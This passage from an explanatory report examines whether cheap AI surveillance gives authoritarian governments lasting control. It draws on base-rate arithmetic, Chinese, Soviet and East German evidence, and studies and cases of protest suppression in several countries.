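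They would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which would require watching people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence on them and encourage whistleblowers to report secret projects. They want these methods to be as non-invasive as possible. But the researchers being watched would include those best placed to expose abuses by the governments running the agreement, so the agreement would also need to protect people who report its own officials.

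Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that continuing to build superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If someone aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This argument is strongest for readers who think alignment might succeed. MIRI thinks it probably will not, and its main reason for accepting the surveillance is to avoid extinction.

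Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, to enforce the agreement, countries might have to take military action against a government that insisted on building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

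## The view that cheap surveillance does not bring lasting control

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that an authoritarian government that can afford to watch everyone may still fail to find the people who will bring it down. They focus mainly on China. They accept that AI helps such governments silence critics and identify opponents, at least in the short run. But they doubt that it can pick future opponents out of a whole population, and they expect attempts to do so to create new grievances.

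### Ten real threats in a million people

If a government lowers its threshold for flagging people as risky, it misses fewer opponents but raises more false alarms, which can turn innocent people against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software cannot remove it because real threats are so rare.

In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it judges 99 percent of each group correctly, it flags about ten real threats and 1 percent of the other 999,990 people. Its precision is

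9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1 percent

The police then have to ignore most of the flags or investigate some 10,000 people who have done nothing.

Human review of the flags creates a bottleneck, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think the system would lose much of its speed as a result. The bottleneck gets worse the more often the government scans. If each flag takes ten hours to review, the 50 analysts in the earlier cost illustration could handle all 10,000 flags in a year. Scanning all 1.4 billion people in China once a year would take about 70,000 analysts, fewer than the Stasi's full-time staff. Scanning them every week would take more than 3.6 million.

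The dilemma is also milder if a flag leads only to closer surveillance. A secret police force could set a low threshold for having software scan someone's messages more closely, and a much higher one for arrest. Innocent people who never learn that a system flagged them have no reason to protest.

### Adding a second check

Machine learning also makes it cheap to recheck the flags. If a second system, also 99 percent accurate, examined everyone the first one flagged, and its errors were independent of the first system's, it would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. A third such system would clear nearly all the rest.

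| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The second round of 10,000 checks would cost about $40,000 at $4 each, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid for an automated investigation. Human analysts paid $20 an hour would cost about $2 million. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true of a single test, but repeated independent tests can change the result a great deal.

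In practice the checks probably would not be independent. Two models that read the same messages are likely to wrongly flag the same people, such as a novelist writing about a coup or a man who jokes about shooting the president. If the second system also wrongly flagged a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first, about 1,090 of them would remain after two checks, and precision would be 0.9 percent. Further checks that made the same mistakes would never raise precision much above 1 percent. A check using different evidence, such as location records or a visit from an officer, would be more independent but would also cost more.

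Nobody could confirm that either system was 99 percent accurate. NIST can measure errors in face search because it knows who is in each photograph, but a secret police force has no list of the ten real threats. It can estimate its false alarms, since nearly everyone it flags must be innocent, but it cannot tell how many opponents it has missed. Even if it knew all ten, testing the system on them could not confirm the figure, because a system that finds only 80 percent of such people would catch all ten about one time in nine. Arresting people does not reveal whether they were real threats, because someone in prison cannot show that they would have done nothing.

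A second check also helps only if the people in charge let it clear suspects. In Xinjiang, a police platform merges data and flags people as risky. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), a secret bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. After what the bulletin calls verification, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps. They criminally detained 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. Those four groups make up about 98 percent of everyone flagged, so verification cleared almost nobody.

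The platform sometimes identified people poorly. Officials found phones registered under false names, people using others' documents, and dead people whose papers were still in use. But the bulletin's instructions were to treat anyone who was hard to check as an even greater risk. Automated second checks would have protected few people from officials with those instructions.

### Rulers who accept punishing the innocent

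Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that false alarms hurt the government by wasting its resources and angering the public. Stalin's mass terror is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), who used secret police archives to study the terror in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, quote Stalin as saying that the goal is achieved even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies. In the example above, two independent checks would already give a precision higher than 5 percent.

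The number of people flagged would not have deterred Stalin either. In the peak years of terror, 1930 to 1932 and 1937 to 1938, special tribunals had 715,272 people executed and 928,892 imprisoned for political offences, together about 1.5 percent of Soviet adults. The system in the example flags 1 percent of the population after a single check. A ruler as brutal as Stalin could imprison everyone flagged and be fairly sure of catching nearly all ten real threats.

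Gregory and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model in which a ruler loses power if the share of enemies in the population exceeds a limit. Let α be the share of enemies, θ the limit, and P the precision with which the secret police label people as enemies. To stay in power, the ruler has to remove a share of the population equal to

m = (α − θ) / (P − θ)

Suppose 5 percent of people are enemies and the ruler can tolerate 3 percent. If the police judge 90 percent of people correctly, only 32 percent of those they identify as enemies are enemies, and he has to remove 6.9 percent of the population. If they judge 99 percent correctly, that share rises to 84 percent and he has to remove only 2.5 percent. In this model, poor information therefore leads to more victims rather than restraint. Better information makes repression easier for the ruler, and so more attractive relative to free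 elections.

The model leaves out a possibility central to Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument, that repression creates enemies. The Soviet record gives their argument some support. In 1930, when the government was seizing the property of richer peasants and forcing others onto collective farms, the secret police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations with about 2.5 million participants. The party leadership worried about punishing the wrong peasants, because it needed their cooperation. By 1937 Stalin was much more secure, and the 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest that relatives of arrested people sent prosecutors each month had little effect.

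False alarms therefore constrain a government only to the extent that it depends on the people it might wrongly punish. China's government today depends on the country's workers and taxpayers much more than a ruler with obedient AI soldiers and officials would.

### People who change what they say

People who know that software monitors their posts change their behavior. They invent slang, use puns, move to private chats or leave their phones at home. A classifier trained on last month's posts then becomes less accurate. Repression also removes the training examples that engineers need, since frightened people do not post their opinions openly.

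The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem and tested it in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs accurate censorship. More data did not easily fix the problem, although text from free countries helped.

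In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about foreign data. He points out that the coded language on Chinese platforms often has no equivalent on Western ones. He advises Chinese people who post on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government cannot collect examples of the code. He also says that in Chinese censorship, AI makes a first scan, but people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

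He also gives an example of how quickly censors can react. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. When a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality, the message never arrived. Censors can easily block a phrase once they know about it, but the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 had no words to block.

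LLMs probably reduce the data problem but do not remove it. An operator can explain a new pun to an LLM in one sentence, and the model can work out what an unfamiliar word means from the rest of a conversation. But it still cannot monitor a conversation in a kitchen with no phone in it.

### Officials who distort the data

Local officials in China depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have reason to hide unrest when Beijing demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate how well it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian fear that a risk score will make distorted data look objective, so that leaders trust it more than they would an official's report.

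Automation could instead reduce this problem by removing some of the officials. In a discussion published by the political scientist Rory Truex, one speaker suggests that a government might use a machine in place of people whose incentives differ from its own. This is plausible for tasks that software can do without a local official, such as reading messages, but less plausible for data that officials enter themselves.

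#### The Henan health codes

During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, and a red code could keep them from travelling or leaving home. In 2022, four rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and customers began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings. Many customers' codes turned red, although they were neither infected nor close contacts of anyone who was.

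Anastasopoulos and Lian use the Henan health code case to show how arbitrary control can discredit a system. The case is poor evidence about thresholds, though, because the officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop and no classifier made a mistake. *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that officials had the codes of 1,317 bank customers changed. Of these customers, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou and the other 871 were elsewhere.

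The scheme worked as a travel ban but did not end the dispute. The city punished five officials in June, but some customers' codes turned red again about three weeks later, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One woman's code turned green within minutes after she called a city hotline, and the city blamed a system upgrade. One customer said about 400 customers still planned to go to Zhengzhou that day. A commentary in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called for harsher punishment of whoever was responsible. The codes let local officials control people's movements cheaply, but also gave them a new way to embarrass the central government.

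#### The end of zero-covid

For nearly three years, China tried to eliminate every Covid-19 outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns. Protests broke out across the country in late November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. It also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then suddenly loosens it.

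Other accounts give the protests a smaller role. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, concludes that the main causes were the cost to the economy and the failure of lockdowns to stop the more infectious Omicron variant. Manufacturing had shrunk for four straight months, and local governments were running short of money. The leadership had already begun to relax the rules on 10 November, more than two weeks before the protests spread. Pei thinks the party could have crushed the protests quickly, and that their main effect was to make a gradual exit abrupt. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, gives them more weight. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, he calls them a major political factor in speeding up the change.

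The episode supports the claim about officials better than the claim about thresholds. By May 2022, the party had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks, according to a count cited in *The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023). Their successors had strong reason to enforce lockdowns too strictly. In Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, officials had locked down an apartment building for over a hundred days although it was in a low-risk area. A fire there on 24 November killed at least ten people and set off the protests. Pei adds that local officials avoided even stocking up on fever medicine, because this might have looked like doubt about Xi's policy. Better software would not have made them more willing to report that the policy was failing.

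### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers had trouble learning what people thought long before AI. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, addressed a crowd in Bucharest that he expected to cheer him, but it jeered. He was dead within four days. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which gives him more reason to feel insecure. Timur Kuran's account of 1989 also relies on people hiding their discontent out of fear.

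In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues test Wintrobe's conclusion with a mathematical model. A ruler sees how much public support he appears to have and decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly but always defeats a challenge. If he does not mobilise, his opponents can overthrow him, but only if he is actually unpopular. Repression makes apparent support a less reliable sign of real support, but also makes mobilising cheaper because the forces are already in place.

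Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and that opponents challenge him if they think he is more than 30 percent likely to be *unpopular*. The cost of mobilising is expressed as a share of the value he places on staying in power.

| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | Result |
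|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | Opponents believe the cheers and do nothing |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 60% | The ruler does not mobilise, opponents challenge him, and he falls 43% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 10% | The ruler mobilises and survives |

Wintrobe's conclusion holds only for moderate repression. In the severe case the ruler knows least about public opinion, but he is safe because he can act as if everyone opposed him. Cheap surveillance could help even a ruler who represses moderately. If it cut his cost of mobilising from 60 percent to 40 percent, he would do better to mobilise than to trust that the cheers were sincere, and he would survive without having learned anything about what people think.

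The model assumes that the security forces obey and win, but real rulers cannot count on either while those forces are human. It also assumes that the ruler and his opponents have the same information about his popularity. Authoritarian governments already try to learn more than their opponents. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) notes that they set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. Software that reads private messages could serve the same purpose.

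#### Fear of a system that may not work

Governments can benefit from surveillance that does not work if people believe it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, citing research showing that people who watch an algorithm err become less willing to rely on it. They recommend publicising those mistakes.

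But declining a program's advice is very different from defying the police. A bank customer whose code turned red for no medical reason learned that the system was dishonest, but also that it could confine her to her home. Some people would respond with anger and others with more caution. Wrongful punishment does weaken one motive for obedience, because keeping out of politics no longer makes people feel safe.

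### Known faces and unknown opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI works well when a government already has a suspect or a photograph. The base rate explains this, since everyone in a picture of a protest was at the protest and the police need only find out their names. If a face search named 450 of 500 protesters correctly and 5 wrongly, its precision would be 99 percent. Precision fell to 0.1 percent when the task was to find people who might protest next year among millions who have done nothing.

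They describe this as a difference of kind, but many cases fall in between. Suppose the police identify one organiser from a photograph and then examine her 200 contacts, ten of whom are also organisers. A system that is 99 percent accurate would flag about ten organisers and two other people, so about 84 percent of those flagged would be organisers. The police could then examine the contacts of those ten. A government that starts from known opponents can therefore find many unknown ones without scanning the whole population, though it would miss people with no links to opponents it had already identified.

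Surveillance could also miss a protest that has no organisers. Pei describes China's protests of November 2022 as spontaneous, and people in many cities had the same grievance because they had lived under the same lockdowns. The police identified participants and punished some of them, but only after the protests had taken place. In East Germany, the Stasi had counted the opposition groups, but the government still fell in 1989.

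### Protest under heavy surveillance

As China has built one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems, public dissent has kept rising, according to data from the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite these data in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Many people protest about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censoring their posts does not resolve these grievances. Carrozza and colleagues add that censorship can draw attention to the removed material, and that constant surveillance may itself reduce trust in the government.

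The rising number of protests is weak evidence that surveillance fails, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. A government can also tolerate many small protests about wages for decades if they never combine into a movement against it. Carrozza and colleagues say that surveillance may well be suppressing some protests. They also accept that it has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, and that in Xinjiang it has supported repression on a previously unimaginable scale.

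In China, neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations still do much of the surveillance. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of keeping order. A Taiwanese research institute put that cost at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than China's official military budget, but this was before governments could use LLMs to read messages.

Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are still becoming authoritarian, where they conclude it helps rulers more than it constrains them. China spent decades building its system on top of an existing network of officials and informants, but a government without such a network can now buy cameras, face search and content filters as a package.

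## Does cheaper surveillance reduce protest and dissent?

The most direct evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police face recognition reduced local unrest. The estimated reduction is moderate and uncertain, and it concerns small local events rather than uprisings that could bring down a government. Other researchers have measured arrests, trust or willingness to speak, mostly under older kinds of surveillance. Recent cases from five places suggest that identifying protesters deters them mainly when the police or courts are ready to punish them.

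### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. Suppose the police in one city expect 100 protests next year and buy a face recognition system, which prevents 40 of them. The police in a calmer city expect 20 protests, buy nothing and get 20. The first city then has 60 protests, three times as many as the second, even though the system cut its protests by 40 percent.

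Chinese police buy more face recognition technology after local unrest. Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and compared prefectures, the administrative areas between provinces and counties. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

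Following a single city over time does not solve the problem, because waves of protest usually die down. If the police buy cameras at the peak of a wave, protests will probably fall afterwards even if the cameras have no effect.

Protest counts leave out the protests that surveillance prevented. If an organiser gives up after a police visit, neither she nor the people who would have joined her are counted. Researchers can estimate how many protests surveillance prevented only by comparing places or times that had different levels of surveillance but were otherwise alike.

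### Face recognition and local unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to make such a comparison, because it affects whether people protest and the police cannot choose it. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder and air pressure, best predicted unrest in a prefecture, given whether people elsewhere in China were protesting that day. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already owned more face recognition.

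It did. The table shows how many standard deviations unrest rose when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it.

| What the local government had already bought | Average amount | One standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police face recognition together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| AI for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

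The last row checks whether the other results arose only because prefectures with modern, capable governments had less unrest. If so, AI bought for hospitals and schools should also have appeared to reduce unrest, but it did not. High-resolution cameras without face recognition did not suppress unrest either, presumably because someone still had to review the footage.

Police forces that bought more face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. The technology therefore appears to have replaced some of the labour that once made surveillance expensive.

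#### How far to trust the estimate

The 25 percent figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level, although two versions that adjust for other differences between prefectures are.

Nobody controlled the weather, but police forces chose how much face recognition to buy, and a force that bought a lot might also have jailed more organisers. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the promotion prospects of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. They could not test for measures that nobody recorded. This limitation matters because troubled places presumably buy more equipment, which would explain why prefectures in the study with more cameras and face recognition had more unrest in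 average weather.

The unrest count comes from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The others were public demands, such as calls for a leader to step down, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The results were similar for all three types. The researchers argue that Chinese censors generally leave news of local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia. But if better surveillance also helped the police keep protests out of the news, the count would fall by more than the actual number of protests.

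Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before the nationwide protests of November 2022 and before the police could have used LLMs to read messages. The study is good evidence that face recognition can suppress some local unrest, but it cannot show whether the same system would stop a national uprising.

### More arrests and less public spending

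In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu studied how Chinese officials used better surveillance once they had it. Xu starts from the problem that a government often cannot tell its committed opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied, so it has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for instance by spending on welfare and farming. If surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, detaining them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

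Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police list of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. Xu compared county budgets in the two groups from 1994 to 2007. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more in the early group, depending on the statistical method.

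In the second phase, the government installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 political detentions across China from 2006 to 2017, using a database that an American congressional commission compiled partly from human rights groups' lists. A pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it otherwise would have. The average for all counties was 0.13 a year, so political detentions in pilot counties nearly doubled.

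The increase was small in absolute terms, at about 63 more detentions a year across all 660 pilot counties, though the true number was probably higher because the database misses cases. Under Granovetter's threshold model, even 63 detentions could matter if the police chose people who would have started protests. But Xu measured repression rather than protest, so his results show that surveillance led to more detentions, not that the detentions reduced protest.

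By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more people than other counties. Xu suggests that local police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The government would have succeeded if the first explanation is right and failed if the second is, but he cannot distinguish between them with his data.

The surveillance also affected people whom the police never noticed, because spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase early than it did elsewhere. The total shortfall in public spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so moving money to security could not account for the whole shortfall. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had. A government that can find its opponents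 more easily may therefore do less to address the complaints that lead people to oppose it.

Machine learning played a limited part in these results. The first phase relied mainly on databases and keyword searches, and the police added face recognition to the cameras only later. Xu's study is therefore about digital surveillance in general.

### What informers did to East Germany

Surveillance can also affect political life after the government responsible for it has gone. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies this in East Germany, where human informers did all the surveillance it covers.

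Their method relies on the fact that East Germany's central government in Berlin decided nearly all policy, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own surveillance strategies. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be alike in most ways but have very different numbers of informers. In the 1980s, the share of a county's people who spied for the Stasi ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent and averaged 0.38 percent.

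The researchers used a survey that followed East Germans from June 1990 until 2010, even when they moved. The researchers compared people by the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 14 more informers for every 10,000 inhabitants, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. People from counties with that many more informers were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. They earned 84 euros less a month, and the share of the period they spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher.

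These effects lasted long after the Stasi could punish anyone, which suggests that surveillance can weaken political participation even after a country becomes a democracy. But they may not carry over to surveillance that uses machine learning. Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, and people who learn that a friend informed on them have good reason to trust others less, while being recorded by a camera involves no such betrayal. Lichter and colleagues also say that their measure captures the effect of the Stasi as a whole, including blocked careers and arrests as well as informing.

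Xu later compared digital and in-person surveillance in China, using experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. In a talk summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), he reported that both deter people from taking part in politics. He also argued that digital surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it intrudes less on people's lives. If he is right, software could deter dissent without people betraying one another, which probably did much of the damage to trust in East Germany.

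### People who stop speaking

Chilling effects are even harder to measure than prevented protests, because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to tell a researcher. Jon Penney counted views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects instead of interviewing people. Views fell suddenly after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

This is good evidence of a chilling effect because reading an encyclopaedia is lawful and the readers did not know anyone was counting. But public interest in terrorism rises and falls for many reasons, and reading about a subject is much less risky than protesting. People also learned more that month about the National Security Agency's surveillance, which had not itself suddenly grown. Secret surveillance can frighten only people who suspect it exists, though it may still help the police make arrests.

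Governments that want to frighten people have a reason to advertise their surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) quotes a notice to users from China's internet regulator, "The cyber police are right by your side." The paper models how each person decides how much dissent to express, given how strongly they want to dissent, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is. The authority in the model adapts its policy to the population. The model explains how self-censorship could spread, but it cannot measure how much of it there is.

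People's fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow rules more closely because they control their own behaviour and watch one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and revise their estimates of the risk. If so, a study of the first months after new cameras appear would exaggerate their lasting effect. Political protest differs from everyday rule-following, however, because the police may punish protesters often enough to keep people afraid.

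Activists may respond to surveillance by changing how they organise. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandans who oppose an oil pipeline, reviews earlier research on such responses. Belonging to a group can make an activist more visible to the state, but the group can also teach its members to avoid surveillance. Activists in Russia have combined public social media accounts with encrypted channels, and activists in South Africa have taught one another about the state's methods. People who have not yet joined a group get none of this help. Cheap surveillance might therefore deter people considering their first protest more than it deters experienced activists.

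### Identification is only part of deterrence

A person deciding whether to protest has reason to care about three things: the chance *i* that the police will identify them, the chance *a* that the authorities will act once they know the name, and the severity *s* of the punishment. Multiplied together, these give

expected punishment = i × a × s

Face search mainly raises *i*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the punishment is a $300 fine and the courts can handle only 4,000 cases from a crowd of 500,000.

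| Protest | Chance of identification | Chance of a fine once identified | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without face search | 2% | 50% | $3.00 |
| Small, with face search | 80% | 50% | $120.00 |
| 500,000 people, with face search | 80% | 1% | $2.40 |

The technology makes the expected punishment for joining the small protest 40 times as high. The increase is much smaller for the large protest, because the police learn 400,000 names but the courts can punish only 4,000 people. The government can still punish the organisers, for whom *a* may be close to 100 percent. It can also raise *s*, as some governments have done with long prison sentences or killing.

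#### Moscow's metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of his protest on Telegram, a messaging service, and arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about $300, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The Russian government neither admitted nor denied using face recognition to find him, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted that it had, and ruled against Russia.

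Without the technology, police probably wouldn't have found the protester, since one man with a cardboard figure would hardly have justified days of detective work. The punishment came from an older and broader restriction, a law that required him to give notice of a solo protest if he used an object like the cardboard figure.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the metro's face recognition system, called Sfera, with five other AI systems in China, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. It finds that features which enable political punishment, such as police access to administrative data collected for other purposes, appear in democracies as well as autocracies.

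After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Moscow police also used the metro's cameras to detain known activists on days when they expected protests. This preventive use depends on a list of people the police already know. In the same months, Russia made criticism of the war punishable by years in prison, and police arrested thousands of people at demonstrations in the ordinary way. Street protest then largely stopped, but so much changed at once that nobody can say how much the cameras contributed.

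#### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 killings

Iranian police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women who appeared in public without a headscarf. Car owners received warnings by text message if a woman in their car had uncovered her hair, and the police impounded some of the cars. Many women in Tehran continued to go without headscarves. The state could detect far more violations than before, but so many women broke the rule that punishing all of them would have been very difficult.

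Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and grew into a nationwide uprising against the government. In January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of people, and the government cut off the internet. The authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more.

Iran's surveillance did not prevent the uprising. The government ended it by killing people on a large scale, and soldiers can fire into a crowd without knowing who is in it. The government also cut off the internet, which deprived it of messages it might have read. Cameras can still help the police find participants afterwards, which may discourage the next protest. The case is strong evidence that surveillance alone is not enough to keep a population quiet, but it does not establish whether an uprising would have come sooner without surveillance.

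#### Pre-emptive detention in India

Indian police can arrest someone without a warrant to prevent a serious offence, and usually hold them for up to 24 hours, which is often long enough to keep an organiser away from a march.

Face search extends this power to people the police do not already know. Police in Delhi filmed protests against a 2019 citizenship law. In December 2019 they used face recognition to screen the crowd at Prime Minister Narendra Modi's rally for people seen in protest footage. After deadly riots in Delhi in February 2020, the home minister said software had identified more than 1,100 people, partly from voter and driving licence photographs.

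Preventive detention also lets police make errors with few consequences. Delhi's police have said they treat a similarity score above 80 percent as a match, but a score of 80 percent does not mean the match has an 80 percent chance of being correct. If officers detain the wrong person before a protest, they can release him the next day without having to prove anything in court.

Local police often already know the leaders of a protest, and they detained such people long before they had face search. Police seldom disclose how they choose whom to detain, so the share of pre-emptive detentions due to software is unknown. That share is probably largest among ordinary participants.

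#### Hong Kong before its rollout

Hong Kong's police plan to start using face recognition with their public cameras in November 2026, more than six years after the city's mass protests ended. In 2019 hundreds of thousands of people marched, many of them in masks, and some protesters cut down lampposts they feared contained surveillance equipment. The police arrested more than 10,000 people. Pandemic rules banned gatherings in 2020, and that June Beijing imposed a national security law with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Opposition parties and trade unions later disbanded.

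Law and ordinary policing therefore suppressed the movement without a citywide face recognition system. The new system could still make a revival harder, because a small group testing whether protest was possible again could no longer rely on masks and crowds for anonymity. A comparison of protest counts before and after November 2026 could miss this effect, because there would be few protests in either period.

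#### "Catch and Revoke" in the United States

In March 2025 the US State Department began "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted review of social media posts by tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department planned to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups on the US list of terrorist organisations. The American constitution makes it very hard to imprison someone for an opinion, but the government claimed much more freedom to cancel a visa.

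The best-known arrest that month was of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in the campus newspaper criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. Federal agents held her for more than six weeks before a judge ordered her release. Her case does not show what AI contributed. Officials later testified that most of the names they reviewed in a related effort came from Canary Mission, a website where private activists publish profiles of critics of Israel, so people had already searched for these critics before the government began.

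The power to cancel visas mattered more than the software, because a student could quickly lose a degree course and a home without a criminal trial. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the Constitution. Noncitizen professors had testified that they stopped writing or protesting because of the arrests. A few public arrests can silence many people who believe that a machine is reading everyone's posts, even if humans chose whom to arrest.

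### Selling surveillance abroad

Governments can buy these systems instead of developing them. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in China helped Chinese companies improve their products and sell them abroad. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Police data may be part of the reason, since a company can use what it learns from the data in other products.

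The researchers identified only 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies, although press releases and news reports probably miss some. Other countries export too. The records they used cover 75 countries. In one case, a German company sold security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and the mainland, and in another, Brazil's federal police used Israeli software against drug smugglers. Technology has also flowed into China. Xu cites lawsuits in which Chinese political prisoners accused the American company Cisco of supplying networking equipment for the Golden Shield Project.

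Ugandan police used a camera network with face recognition to look for suspects after deadly protests in November 2020. They had bought the system from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million. Buying it saved Uganda the cost of developing the software, but the police still needed officers to make arrests, and the purchase did not include a complete set of named photographs to search.

Sales figures are weak evidence of the effect on dissent. A buyer may install the cameras badly or use them mostly against thieves, and governments that expect protests may be the most eager to buy them. Measuring the effect in other countries would require the same careful comparisons that Beraja and colleagues made within China, but those countries may publish much less about what their police buy.

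### What evidence would settle the question

A random rollout would give the clearest answer. If a government drew lots to decide which districts received face recognition first, any later difference in protest between the early and late districts would probably be due to the system. No government is likely to do this for research, but delivery delays or rigid budget rules can have a similar effect. China's camera pilots came fairly close to a random rollout. They arrived in three waves, spread fairly evenly across the provinces, and Xu found no link between a county's past political arrests and its selection.

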